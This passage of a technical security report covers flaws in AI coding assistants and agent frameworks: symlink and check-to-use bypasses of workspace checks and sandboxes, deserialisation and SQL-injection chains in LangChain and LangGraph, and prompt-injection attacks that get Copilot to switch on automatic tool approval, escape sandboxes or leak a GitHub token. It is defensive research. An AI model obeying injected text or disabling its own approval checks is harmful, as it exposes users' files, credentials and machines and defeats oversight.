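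These records don't identify a Windsurf version that users can confidently upgrade to. Users can still limit the damage by restricting the editor from outside. NVIDIA recommends running the editor and every tool and script it starts in a sandbox, preferably under a separate user account. If that sandbox contains only the project, a faulty file tool can't reach the user's other files.

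## Symbolic links and changes between check and use

A sandbox that contains only the project also deals with symbolic links, which path checks often get wrong. If one of the names in a path is a symbolic link, the path can lie inside the workspace while the file it opens lies outside. UT Austin course slides on agent permissions give the example of a workspace `/repo` in which `exports/latest` is a link to `/private/payroll`. The path `/repo/exports/latest` contains no `..` and begins with the right directory, but a program that opens it gets the payroll data.

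The operating system works through a path one name at a time, and when it reaches a link, it continues from the path stored in the link. Most programs need no special code for this, so projects can use links to share a library or a dataset. Git, the version control system that most developers use to share code, stores links along with ordinary files, so downloading a stranger's repository can create a link on the developer's machine.

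A symbolic link gives nobody new rights, so an attacker who plants one needs it to be followed by a program with more rights than the attacker has, such as a coding agent running under the developer's account.

### The gap between the check and the open

The Python function `read_in_workspace`, which resolves a path before comparing it with the workspace, would refuse `exports/latest`. However, it resolves the path first and opens the file afterwards, and the path may lead somewhere else by then. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the write below, the tool checks the path correctly and the file still lands outside `/work/app`:

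```
FILE TOOL                               ANOTHER PROCESS

1. Resolve out/report.txt
   Result: /work/app/out/report.txt
2. Compare with /work/app: inside
3. Ask the user, who approves

4. Replace the directory "out"

with a link to /work/private
5. Open /work/app/out/report.txt
   The system follows the new link
6. Write to /work/private/report.txt
```

On an ordinary server, an attacker usually needs an account on the machine and good timing to carry out step 4, because the gap may last a fraction of a millisecond. Agents weaken both requirements. Many of them run shell commands, so an attacker can use an injected prompt to make the agent create the link. And if the tool requires the user's approval between the check and the open, the gap lasts until the user answers.

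If a program never resolves symbolic links, an attacker doesn't need the gap between check and use, because the link can be there from the start. Versions of OpenAI's Codex command-line agent before 0.12.0 followed links out of the working directory, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-55345*. A year later, the same basic mistake appeared in several of the best-known coding assistants.

### GhostApproval

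In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz tested a symbolic link on one AI coding assistant, which followed it and wrote to a file outside the workspace. They then tested six products and found some version of the problem in all of them. Wiz published *GhostApproval* on 8 July 2026. Google, one of the six vendors, owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes.

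The test repository held a symbolic link named `project_settings.json` and a README file whose setup instructions included adding some text to that file. The link pointed to a sensitive file in the developer's home directory. In one version, this was the list of keys accepted for logging in to the account over SSH, a standard system for remote login. When the user asked the assistant to set up the project, it followed the README and added the attacker's key to the list.

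The attacker could then log in without a password if the machine accepted SSH connections from the attacker's network, which many laptops don't. Wiz also wrote to `~/.zshrc`, which the shell runs when the user opens a terminal, so that version of the attack needs no incoming connection.

| Product | Behaviour in Wiz's tests | Vendor response by 8 July 2026 | CVE | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
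| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered an Undo button | Fixed | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | Asked first, but named only the link | Rejected the report | None listed | Disputed |
| Augment | Read and wrote without asking | Acknowledged, no fix | None listed | None |
| Cursor | Asked first, but showed only the link's path | Fixed | CVE-2026-50549, shared with another finding | 3.0 |
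| Google Antigravity | Asked first, but showed only the link's path | Fixed | Google was considering one | Fix deployed 22 May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Wrote first, then showed Accept and Reject buttons | Acknowledged, no fix | None listed | None |

Three of the dialogs named the link instead of its target, so a careful user would have seen a request to edit a project settings file and had no reason to refuse. In Amazon Q and Windsurf, even an accurate dialog would have come too late to prevent the change. An Undo button can restore the file's old contents, but it can't reverse a login made before the user clicks it.

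Augment's behaviour was arguably the worst of the six, because it had no dialog for reads or writes. Wiz made a link from `config.json` to a file of fake AWS credentials outside the workspace and asked whether the project contained any AWS keys. The agent followed the link and reported the key in the chat.

In some of the tests, the model's output identified the link before the write. Wiz quotes Claude Code's reasoning as describing the file as a symbolic link to the Claude settings file, but the dialog named only `project_settings.json`. (Wiz also attributes the same sentence about a shell configuration file to both Claude Code and Augment, so one of those quotations may be misplaced.) The model's remark made no difference because the dialog did not include it. A model can't be relied on to identify a link every time, but ordinary code can reliably find the link's target with a single function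 call.

Amazon Q's editor plugins share a background program called the language server. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the first safe plugin versions as 2.20 for Visual Studio Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors and 2.7.4 for Eclipse, and 1.94.0.0 of the AWS toolkit for Visual Studio. It offers no workaround for older versions. The server normally updates itself, and reloading the editor triggers the update, but the old version can remain if a company network blocks automatic updates.

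Windsurf's owner, Cognition, acknowledged Wiz's report on 23 June, almost four months after Wiz sent it. HiddenLayer got even less of a response to its own Windsurf report in 2025. Users of Windsurf and Augment can check for a release note that mentions symbolic links. Until they find one, it is safer to open unfamiliar repositories only in a sandbox. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone has used GhostApproval in a real attack.

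### Anthropic's rejection and what Claude Code does now

Anthropic rejected the report within a day. It said that users must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts there, and that the user in Wiz's scenario had also approved the edit. Wiz answered that people can only consent to an edit if the dialog shows which file will change.

The first half of Anthropic's reason has some force, because a hostile project that a user trusts can often run code anyway, for instance through its build scripts. The second half is much weaker, because the user approved a change to a settings file in the project, not to their login keys. People disagree more widely about how much a user's trust should count in classifying a flaw, but a dialog that names the wrong file is a defect regardless.

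Vendors have been inconsistent about this. SecurityWeek reports that Google rejected a similar finding, SymJack, because it regards the user's explicit approval as intended behaviour. Yet Google fixed GhostApproval, where the user had also approved the write. Cursor declined the SymJack report, saying it already knew about the issue. Anthropic called the report out of scope, but a few weeks later changed Claude Code to resolve links before asking for approval and to show the real destination.

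It's unclear when Claude Code users first got a useful warning. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had shipped a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a newer version of Claude Code, 2.1.42. If that is the version Wiz tested, the warning either failed to appear or didn't name the link's target. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

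According to Anthropic's documentation, the Edit and Write tools in the current version of Claude Code refuse a path that is itself a link and direct the model to the link's target. A write can still pass through a link if a directory in the path is a link, or if a shell command writes the file. When such a write would leave the working directories, Claude Code asks for approval in `acceptEdits` mode and shows the real destination in the prompt. Users in `bypassPermissions` mode get no prompt.

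Claude Code also checks its permission rules against both the requested path and the resolved path. An allow rule covers a file only if both paths match, and a deny rule applies if either one does. Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code could still open a file through a link when the user had denied access to it, as OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records. GitLab lists another link-following flaw, CVE-2026-25724, with a fix in version 2.1.7.

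### When the path cannot be resolved

A program that resolves symbolic links has to decide what to do when resolution fails. It can't simply refuse access, because some libraries, including JavaScript's, return an error for a file that doesn't exist yet, and agents often create new files. Two products fell back to a weaker check in this case, and in both, that check let links through.

One was Anthropic's filesystem MCP server, in the second of the two flaws that Elad Beber reported, CVE-2025-53109. Reduced to its logic, the server's check worked like this:

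```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if real is outside the allowed directories:
        raise an error
    return real
on any error:
    # intended for files that do not exist yet
    check the directory that contains path
    return path
```

When given a link to a forbidden file, the code resolved it, detected that the target was outside the allowed directories and raised an error. The code's own error handler then caught that error and checked the directory containing the link instead. That directory was allowed, so the code returned the link's own path for the server to open. Beber showed that this gave access to any file the server's account could open.

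In Beber's demonstration, a user with limited rights made the link in a neighbouring directory that the server wrongly accepted because of its string comparison. An attacker who can write to the allowed directory can make the link there. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), release 2025.7.1, which fixed the string comparison, also fixes the symbolic link flaw.

The Cursor editor had a similar problem. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks, found in it. Before writing to a file, Cursor's agent resolved the path and checked that it was inside the project. If the agent could not resolve the path, it used the original one instead, so a link inside the project always passed the check, even if it pointed outside. The agent then wrote to the file without asking the user.

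An injected prompt could get the agent to create a symbolic link and then make path resolution fail. CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) gives two causes of this failure, a missing target and a path without read permission. The attacker's text could come from a web search result or through an MCP server for an ordinary service, so the victim only had to make a harmless request. Ravia used the flaw to overwrite the helper program that ran Cursor's sandbox, after which commands ran without a sandbox.

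The other DuneSlide flaw, CVE-2026-50548, does not involve links. Cursor 2.x automatically ran terminal commands in a sandbox that allowed writes to the current working directory. The sandbox was supposed to restrict the model's input, but the model could set that directory through an optional `working_directory` argument, and whatever directory it named became writable. CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) therefore classes the flaw as path traversal.

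Cursor rejected both reports on 23 February because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. It reopened them after Ravia escalated them to the company's security team.

Wiz and Ravia both use the number CVE-2026-50549, but they describe different flaws. The official record covers only Ravia's finding, in which the agent writes without approval after it fails to resolve the path. In Wiz's test, the user approved the write, but Cursor misled them by showing the link's path instead of its target's. Anyone who counts flaws by CVE number will therefore count these two as one.

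Wiz and Ravia both give Cursor 3.0 as the fixed version, but their dates differ. Wiz's timeline lists the fix as released on 5 June. Ravia dates version 3.0 to 2 April and says Cursor confirmed on 1 June that it included the link fix. Ravia's account is more specific, so users who upgraded in April probably had the fix well before the CVE record appeared on 25 June.

### A link made inside the sandbox

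OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-39861, describes a flaw in Claude Code in which two processes with different rights each carried out part of the exploit. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, while its main process runs outside it with the user's ordinary rights.

The sandbox prevented a command from writing outside the workspace but allowed it to create a symbolic link inside the workspace that pointed outside. Creating the link changed nothing outside the workspace, but when the main process later wrote to a path beneath the link, it followed the link and wrote to the outside location without asking the user. An attacker needed a prompt injection that made the agent run the sandboxed command, but did not need precise timing, because the link could stay in place until the next write.

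As with Semantic Kernel's download helper, the harmful write happened on the host. A developer who reviews the sandbox and the file tools separately could approve both and miss the problem. The main process has to treat every link in the workspace as untrusted, including links that appeared after the session began.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. OSV credits the finding to a HackerOne user called philts, not Wiz, and it is separate from GhostApproval. A later sandbox escape also involved links, along with Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), it affected versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163. Version 2.1.173 is therefore a sensible minimum for anyone who updates Claude Code by hand.

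### Repairs and their limits

The simplest repair is to resolve the path before checking it and before asking the user for approval. Wiz recommends this, and also recommends explicitly warning the user if the real path is outside the workspace and writing nothing until the user agrees. If the program can't resolve the path, it should refuse the operation. For a new file, it can resolve the parent directory instead, but it must also confirm that the final name is not a link. Otherwise, a link to a missing file outside the workspace would pass the check, and the write would create that file.

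This would have stopped the GhostApproval tests if the user had read the warning. It doesn't stop another process from changing the path while the dialog is open. To catch such changes, Claude Code checks that the path still resolves to the approved location when a tool opens the file.

Checking the path again just before opening it leaves a much shorter gap between check and use. The program can close the gap by opening the file first and then checking the file descriptor, which stays attached to the same file even if somebody replaces the name. For writes, the program must open the file without creating or emptying it, because those changes would happen before the check.

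A program can also ask the operating system to refuse links. On Linux and macOS, the `O_NOFOLLOW` option makes an open fail if the last name in the path is a link. The system checks for the link as part of the open, so the file can't be swapped for a link between the two. But the option still follows links earlier in the path. In the diagram above, the link is `out` and the last name is `report.txt`, so the write would still succeed. Refusing every link in a path would stop the write, but would also break projects that use links for ordinary purposes.

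Linux 5.6 and later offer a more complete solution, the `openat2` system call. The program opens the workspace directory, then requests a file relative to it with the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` option. The kernel rejects the request if a link or `..` would lead outside that directory, but relative links that stay inside still work. Because the kernel applies this rule as it follows the path, replacing `out` with a link to `/work/private` just before the open causes an error instead of a write outside the workspace.

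Python's `open` and JavaScript's `fs.readFile` don't use this option, so developers need extra code to use it and another method on other operating systems. The option also does not detect hard links, which are additional names for the same file and contain no path to follow. Git does not transfer hard links, but a shell command can create one if the sandbox and file permissions allow it and both names are on the same file system.

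The largest gap is that `openat2` protects only the code that calls it, not the scripts that an agent runs. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's Read and Edit deny rules also do not cover scripts that open files themselves, and it recommends the operating system sandbox for those scripts. The Claude Code flaw shows that this sandbox can still fail if the main process follows links it finds inside the sandbox.

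## File access hidden in framework internals

A path check in a file tool covers only the files the agent opens through that tool. Frameworks also open files and query databases in their own code, for example to load prompts, expand file references in messages, and save and restore an agent's state. This code can run even if the developer has given the agent no tools, so a chatbot that only answers questions may still expose a login key or another customer's conversation.

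Attackers reach these flaws in different ways, which press coverage often fails to distinguish. A flaw is model-reachable if the attacker only has to get text to the agent, in a chat message or a document. It is API-reachable if the attacker has to send a request to the API of the application around the agent, and the faulty code uses a value from that request. In that case, the model may not run at all. Other flaws take effect only when a developer loads a file that the attacker prepared.

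Whether the model can reach a flaw also depends on the application's design. If a developer takes a flawed function that is reachable through the API and wraps it in a tool, the model supplies the function's arguments and can reach the flaw in that application.

| Framework feature and flaw | Harmful input | Who can supply it | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain prompt loading, CVE-2026-34070 | A path inside a prompt configuration | The writer of a file that a developer loads, or an API caller if the application accepts configurations | `langchain-core` 1.2.22 |
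| PraisonAI file mentions, GHSA-2rcg-mm5h-xchx | A path after `@file:` | Anyone who can send the agent a message or edit its workflow file | `praisonaiagents` 1.6.59 |
| LangChain object restoring, CVE-2025-68664 | A reserved key in data that the application saves and reloads | Someone whose text influences the model's output, or an API caller | `langchain-core` 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 |
| LangGraph history in SQLite, CVE-2025-67644 | A field name in a search filter | An API caller | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
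| LangGraph history in Redis, CVE-2026-27022 | A field name in a search filter | An API caller | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| LangGraph state restoring, CVE-2026-28277 | Saved state that names a function to run | Someone who already has a way to insert saved state | `langgraph` 1.0.10 |

### Loading a prompt from a file

LangChain is a popular open-source framework for building applications around LLMs. Its `load_prompt` function reads a configuration file and builds a prompt template, a reusable text with gaps for values such as the user's question. The configuration can contain the template's text or give the path of another file that contains it:

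```yaml
_type: prompt
input_variables: [question]
template_path: prompts/answer.txt
```

Before version 1.2.22 of `langchain-core`, the loader opened any path it found in the configuration, including absolute paths and paths containing `../`. A developer could easily miss this in a review, because the application's code names only the configuration file, which the developer does want to load, and the hostile path is inside that file.

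The loader checked file extensions, accepting only `.txt` for template text and JSON or YAML for lists of examples. This rules out a typical private login key, which has no extension, but many programs keep passwords and access tokens in text or JSON files.

LangChain makes the file's contents part of the template but doesn't send them to the attacker by itself. They leak if the application displays the template or the model repeats part of its prompt in a reply. A service that lets customers upload prompt configurations is therefore the most exposed, because the attacker can both supply the path and read the result. The risk is smaller for a developer who loads a stranger's configuration on a laptop, since the attacker would need another way to see the output.

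Text that the model reads can't trigger this flaw on its own, because the model doesn't select the configuration. Version 1.2.22 rejects absolute paths and `..` by default. Applications can restore the old behaviour with the `allow_dangerous_paths` argument, which is only safe for configurations that the developer wrote or has checked.

### File mentions that bypass the tools

PraisonAI lets people refer to a file in a message by typing `@file:` and a path. The framework's `MentionsParser` then reads the file into the prompt. This happens without a tool call, so the model cannot refuse the read.

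According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3527* (2026), the parser first looked for the file in the workspace. If the file wasn't there, it tried the path again without the workspace. Reduced to its logic, the code did this:

```
path = workspace / name
if path does not exist:
    path = name
read the file at path
```

The first line is unsafe, and so is the fallback in the third line, which the advisory identifies as the cause. Joining a name to the workspace path doesn't keep the result inside the workspace, so deleting only the fallback from an old copy would leave the flaw in place.

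The advisory's sample fix also has a weakness. It resolves the path and removes the fallback, but then compares the paths as strings, the same mistake as in Anthropic's filesystem server. The advisory later recommends a better check, comparing path components with `os.path.commonpath`, which PraisonAI already used when reading agents' skill files.

This flaw is model-reachable in the sense that ordinary message text can trigger it, although the parser reads the file without any action by the model. OSV lists messages to Telegram, Discord and Slack bots, web interface input, and YAML workflow configurations as possible routes. It doesn't list web pages or documents that the agent retrieves, so a mention hidden in one of those may not work.

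A public bot is the worst case because it replies to the person who wrote the mention. Even if the model declines to repeat a private key, the key is already in its context. The parser reads files as text, including `.env` files, cloud credentials and source code.

According to the advisory, the flaw is particularly dangerous in bots because they approve tool calls automatically by default. Turning automatic approval off would be unlikely to stop the file read, since a mention isn't a tool call. The setting probably matters more for what an attacker does afterwards.

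Thai Son Dinh of VinSOC Labs found the flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-2rcg-mm5h-xchx* (2026) lists all versions of the `praisonaiagents` package before 1.6.59 as affected. The main PraisonAI package is numbered separately and has already passed version 4.5, so users can't tell from its version number whether they have the fix.

### LangGrinch and the secrets in restored objects

Serialisation converts an object in a program's memory into text or bytes so that it can be stored, and deserialisation rebuilds the object later. The stored data has to describe what kind of object to build, so an attacker who can alter that data may be able to choose the object.

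LangChain marks its own serialised objects with a reserved key, `lc`. When it reloads a dictionary (a set of named values) that contains this key, it builds a LangChain object instead of returning plain data. Microsoft traces CVE-2025-68664, nicknamed LangGrinch, to the functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, which did not escape the key in dictionaries that came from a user. If the application saved such a dictionary and later reloaded it, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects.

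To keep API keys out of saved data, LangChain saves a reference to the key instead. On reload, it can fill in the value from an environment variable, a named setting that a process receives when it starts. Developers commonly keep API keys and database passwords in these variables. In affected versions, an attacker could exploit this feature by forging a reference to a variable of their choice, and by default LangChain would put its value in the rebuilt object.

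The attacker still has to get the secret out. An application might return the object containing it in a reply or write the object to a log that the attacker can read. Microsoft also warns that an attacker could make LangChain instantiate unintended classes, some of which run code with side effects on creation. For instance, a class that opens a network connection could send the secret out.

None of this involves a file path, so even a perfect path check wouldn't help. The attacker may still get the same keys they would get by reading an `.env` file, because many developers load their environment variables from one.

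Model output can trigger LangGrinch when an application saves and reloads it. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point describes such an attack in Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. The attacker asks the agent to call a tool with certain parameters. The tool can be harmless and the request can look innocent, because the damage happens later, when LangChain saves the call and rebuilds it. An application that never reloads such data is not exposed in this way.

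Tal calls the LangChain flaw remote code execution, meaning that a remote attacker can run programs on the server. But his colleague Yarden Porat writes in *From SQLi to RCE* (2026) that the LangGrinch route does not lead to code execution. Tal doesn't give a CVE number, so he may have had a different LangChain flaw in mind. The evidence suggests that LangGrinch can leak secrets and create unintended objects, which is reason enough to upgrade.

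Attacks would be hard to spot. Microsoft suggests looking for LangChain processes that try to access sensitive environment variables or make unexpected network connections right after an exchange with a model. Network connections are the more practical sign, because Python normally reads environment variables from the process's own memory. Microsoft's published query only finds machines with vulnerable versions installed and can't show whether anyone has attacked them.

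### LangGraph's saved state

LangGraph extends LangChain for agents that work through many steps. Its checkpointers save the agent's state at each step, so the agent can resume after an interruption or go back to an earlier point. A developer can keep this state in SQLite, a small database stored in a single file, and search it with `get_state_history()`.

The search accepts a filter made of field names and values, such as the field `user_id` with the value `alice`. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer passed the values to the database separately from the SQL command, which is the standard protection against SQL injection (input that changes the command itself), but it wrote the field names directly into the command. This is safe if the developer chooses the names, but some applications may pass on a whole filter from a user's request. An attacker can then put a quotation mark in a field name,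 followed by their own SQL.

CVE-2025-67644 probably exposes stored data even without a second flaw. The query reads a table that can contain many users' sessions, so an attacker who changes the query's conditions could request another user's session.

Porat combined it with the unsafe deserialisation flaw, CVE-2026-28277, to run commands on the server:

1. The attacker calls the application's history function with SQL in a field name.
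2. The SQL adds an invented row to the query's results. It uses `UNION SELECT`, which appends the results of one query to those of another.
3. The checkpointer treats the row as a saved checkpoint and rebuilds the state in it. The row also names its own storage format, so the attacker can select msgpack, a compact binary format.
4. LangGraph's code for msgpack reads the name of a Python module, the name of a function and an argument from the data. It imports the module and calls the function, which can be one that runs shell commands.

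LangGraph needs something like step 4 because msgpack has no built-in way to represent custom Python objects. The mistake was letting the data specify any function. A list of permitted types would have blocked the attack while still allowing ordinary state to load.

*The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) points out that the invented row appears only in the query's results and never enters the database. Someone who inspected the checkpoint table after an attack would therefore find nothing unusual. The attacker could open any file that the server's account can open, without using a file tool or having the model process any text.

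An attacker can reach this chain through an API, but it works only if a team hosts LangGraph itself, uses the SQLite checkpointer and lets users control the filter. Porat says LangChain's managed service isn't vulnerable; it runs on PostgreSQL rather than SQLite. Porat puts LangGraph's downloads at more than 50 million a month, but that figure includes repeated downloads by automated builds and doesn't show how many applications expose the filter.

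CVE-2026-27022 is the same kind of injection in the checkpointer for Redis, another data store. According to a Check Point summary, the chain is exploitable with either the SQLite or the Redis checkpointer. In another Check Point publication, Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite and describes the Redis flaw as a parallel issue. Teams that use Redis should patch as if the summary is right.

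Check Point reported all three flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain's developers fixed the SQLite injection on 10 December, which broke the demonstrated chain. They fixed the Redis injection on 20 February 2026 and the deserialisation flaw on 5 March. Until then, an attacker who could insert saved state another way, such as through write access to the database, could still have used the deserialisation flaw.

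Porat gives two version numbers for that last fix: `langgraph` 1.0.10 in the summary and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 in the timeline. These are separate packages, so requiring both is safest. The timeline also misprints the flaw's number as CVE-2026-28227.

The researchers also found weaknesses in the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers, which inserted settings declared as integers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into SQL. Python doesn't enforce type annotations at runtime, so a caller could supply text instead. Check Point treated the fixes as precautionary and did not report a working attack.

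### "No Tools Required"

Porat and Tal presented their wider research at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. In *Black Hat 2026*, Vaughan (2026) gives the talk's title as "No Tools Required: Post-Injection Exploitation Across AI Agent Frameworks". The talk covered eleven flaws in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK.

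The flaws are of familiar types, which morphic, relaying the technology news site The Register, lists as insecure deserialisation, path traversal, server-side request forgery and use-after-free. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server fetch an address they choose, which may belong to an internal service that outsiders can't reach. A program with a use-after-free flaw keeps using memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker corrupt data or run code.

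Check Point's detailed write-up covers the LangGraph flaws, and much of what is public about the others comes from the press and Tal's interview. The totals also differ. Tal told Claroty that the pair had reported 21 findings and received 12 CVE numbers. Some of the extra findings may come from Cloudflare's Code Mode, the subject of a separate talk, which Tal lists among the software they audited. That wouldn't explain the extra CVE numbers, because Tal says Cloudflare declined to issue any.

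In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user's injected prompt could place a payload in the saved checkpoints. When another user rewound the session, the framework rebuilt that state and the payload could run on the server. A filter that examined only the second user's messages would not detect the attack. This flaw is model-reachable, unlike the LangGraph chain, which also involves restoring checkpoints.

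Microsoft hardened the framework and paid a $10,000 bounty. According to morphic, it issued no CVE because the framework wasn't yet generally available. Tal says Microsoft replaced the whole serialisation system, a much larger repair than adding the missing checks behind most of the other findings.

CrewAI extracted text from PDFs with a vulnerable parser, so an attacker only had to get the agent to read a malicious file. Tal suspects the developers didn't realise how much the library did when they called its text extraction function. It also processed images, fonts and compressed data, and an attacker can hide a malformed object in any of these. Screening the visible text for suspicious instructions would not help, because the harmful input is in the document's binary data.

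Callahan (2026) reports in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* that Google's ADK contained a development assistant that was not listed among the applications but still answered requests over the web, with no login by default. The assistant could write files. If it wrote a Python file that the server then imported, its code ran and could read API keys and Google Cloud service account credentials. ADK's command for deploying an agent to Cloud Run, Google's hosting service, also put this unprotected assistant online.

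Google initially refused to classify this as a bug. It later made a partial fix and paid $3,133.70, but issued no CVE. The Register reported these details, but morphic could not find a Google advisory confirming the full sequence. Google's own deployment command puts this development tool on the public internet, which weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that developers should keep it off.

The fix was partial and has no CVE number, so ADK users should check which addresses their deployed server responds to and require a login for all of them.

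## From file access to data theft and code execution

The unprotected assistant in Google's ADK could only write files, but the attacker's code ran once the server imported one of them. Security researchers call this escalation, which means using one kind of access to gain a stronger one. Escalation often fails, as when an attacker gets an agent to read a private key that never leaves the machine, or to write a script that no program opens.

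### What an attacker still needs

A read becomes theft only when the file's contents reach the attacker. After the read, the contents are in the model's context, and they can leave it in several ways. The agent can repeat them in its reply, which works for an attacker chatting with a public bot but not for one who hid instructions in a document on someone else's laptop, because that reply goes to the victim. The agent, or another program on the machine, can also send the contents in a request to the attacker's server. Or the agent can write them to a file the attacker can read, such as one in a public repository.

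A write becomes code execution when four conditions hold:

1. **The target is writable.** The tool must accept the path, and the operating system must let the account write there.
2. **The attacker controls enough of the content.** A shell script usually carries on after a line that fails, so one good line among rubbish may be enough. A settings file in a strict format may not load at all if it contains a stray character.
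3. **Some program later interprets the file.** It may run the file as code or read it as settings that name a command to run.
4. **Something triggers that program.** This could be a login, a restart or another tool call by the same agent.

If any of the four conditions is missing, the attacker may still destroy data, but the write doesn't start a program. If all of them hold, the attacker rarely needs a file tool again, because a program running under the user's account can read that user's files and send them out.

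### How a GitHub token left the machine

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes tests from May 2025 in which a GitHub researcher tried to steal data through Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The researcher put instructions in a GitHub issue, a public message about a software project, and then asked Copilot what the issue said. Copilot followed the instructions and read a local file containing the user's GitHub token, which works like a password. VS Code ran its file-reading tool without asking the user for approval.

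The attack then had to send the token to the researcher's server. Copilot had a tool for fetching web pages, and VS Code asked for confirmation unless the site was on a list of trusted domains. However, the code matched the address against a text pattern instead of splitting it into its parts, so an address on any server passed if `.github.com` appeared in the right form later in it. Comparing file paths as strings is a similar mistake. The agent put the token in such an address, and the request delivered it to the researcher's server.

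An attacker could also use a second tool, Simple Browser, which did not even require the faulty pattern. Its description said it was for testing local websites, but it also opened external ones without user confirmation.

VS Code's developers stopped using the trusted domain list for the fetch tool, and both tools now ask before opening a new address. GitHub also lists a new confirmation for reading or writing files outside the workspace, which addresses the first step of the theft, reading the file. GitHub doesn't give version numbers for these changes.

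An attacker who has the token no longer needs the agent. The attacker can use the token from another computer, with whatever access it grants, until the user revokes it.

### Files that other programs run

For a write, the important question is which program will read the file next. The published cases fall into five classes.

| Write target | What reads it | Usual trigger | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
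| Start-up and login files | The operating system, the shell or the login service | Signing in or opening a terminal | The Startup folder script in the Semantic Kernel chain |
| The agent's settings and tool configuration | The agent or the editor around it | Often the write itself | Copilot's approval setting |
| Version-control configuration | Git | A Git command | A filter in `.git/config` |
| Application source | The language runtime or a build tool | An import, restart or build | The Python file in Google's ADK |
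| The sandbox's own components | The agent's main process | The next sandboxed command | The helper program that Ravia overwrote in Cursor |

Start-up and login files normally lie outside the workspace, so a correct path check protects them. An attacker who changes one must also wait for the user to do something. The list of accepted SSH keys differs in that the login service only reads it as data, but an attacker who adds a key to it can log in and run commands by hand.

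An agent's settings files are often inside the workspace, where a path check permits writes. Products read these files from fixed, documented locations, so an attacker doesn't need to explore the victim's machine to find them. Some products reload the files as soon as they change.

Application source is the hardest class of file to protect with path restrictions, because a coding agent has to edit it. The practical safeguard is for someone to read each change before anything runs it. The agent should have no access to the sandbox's components, since it could otherwise replace the code that enforces its restrictions.

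### GitHub Copilot's approval setting

In June 2025, Copilot could create and edit files in the workspace without the user's approval. VS Code showed Keep and Undo buttons afterwards, but the change was already on disk, so clicking Keep had no effect.

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he turned this into code execution. He looked for VS Code features whose settings are stored in the project folder and found `chat.tools.autoApprove`. When this setting is true in `.vscode/settings.json`, Copilot runs its tools without asking for confirmation. The feature was experimental but present in the ordinary version of VS Code.

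The attack, CVE-2025-53773, began with an injected instruction to add the setting, placed in a source file, a web page or the result of a tool call. Copilot created the folder and the file if they didn't exist. The setting took effect immediately, and the agent then ran a terminal command of the attacker's choice without giving the user a chance to refuse it. Rehberger showed this on Windows and macOS and reported that it also worked on Linux.

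All four conditions held. The settings file was writable without approval, the attacker needed only one line in it, VS Code interpreted the file, and the automatic reload was the trigger. The added line only switched off the confirmation, and the command ran through a terminal tool that Copilot already had. A malware scanner would have found nothing to flag in the settings file, because it contained no malicious program.

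A correct path check wouldn't have helped either, because `.vscode/settings.json` was inside the workspace. An agent also needs a separate rule for files that control its own behaviour.

GitHub's researcher found a variant that did cross the workspace boundary. The agent changed the user's VS Code settings, replacing the command that starts an MCP server. VS Code reloaded the configuration at once and ran the new command, which opened the calculator before the researcher could review the edit.

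Microsoft asked Rehberger for other examples, and he named false MCP server entries and `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for jobs such as building a project. He also warned that when developers use several agents in one project, one agent could edit another's configuration and add commands to that agent's approved list. A product that protects only its own settings therefore leaves the other agents exposed.

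Rehberger demonstrated that a hijacked Copilot could download malware and connect the machine to a remote control server. He also argued that such an attack could spread like a virus if the malware added hidden instructions to the victim's other projects and other developers passed them on. This is plausible once an attacker can run code on a developer's machine, but he doesn't describe testing it. His tests with invisible text worked several times, but he calls that method very unreliable and says models often refused it.

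Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, later said it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported it too, and Ari Marzouk appears to have found it at about the same time.

GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected before 17.14.12. This is little help to people who use VS Code, because Visual Studio is a separate product with its own version numbers. VS Code users should check that their version is newer than August 2025 and that it asks before Copilot edits a configuration file. GitHub said this confirmation was available in the preview edition and due soon in the others.

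### Cursor's list of MCP servers

The Cursor editor lists its MCP servers in `mcp.json`. Each entry can contain a command that starts a server on the user's machine, so adding an entry can mean choosing a program to run there.

Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes a flaw in Cursor that his team at Aim Labs named CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). Cursor started any new entry in `mcp.json` as soon as it appeared, without confirmation. It also saved the agent's suggested edits to that file to disk before the user had accepted them, so the command in a new entry had already run by the time the user could click Reject.

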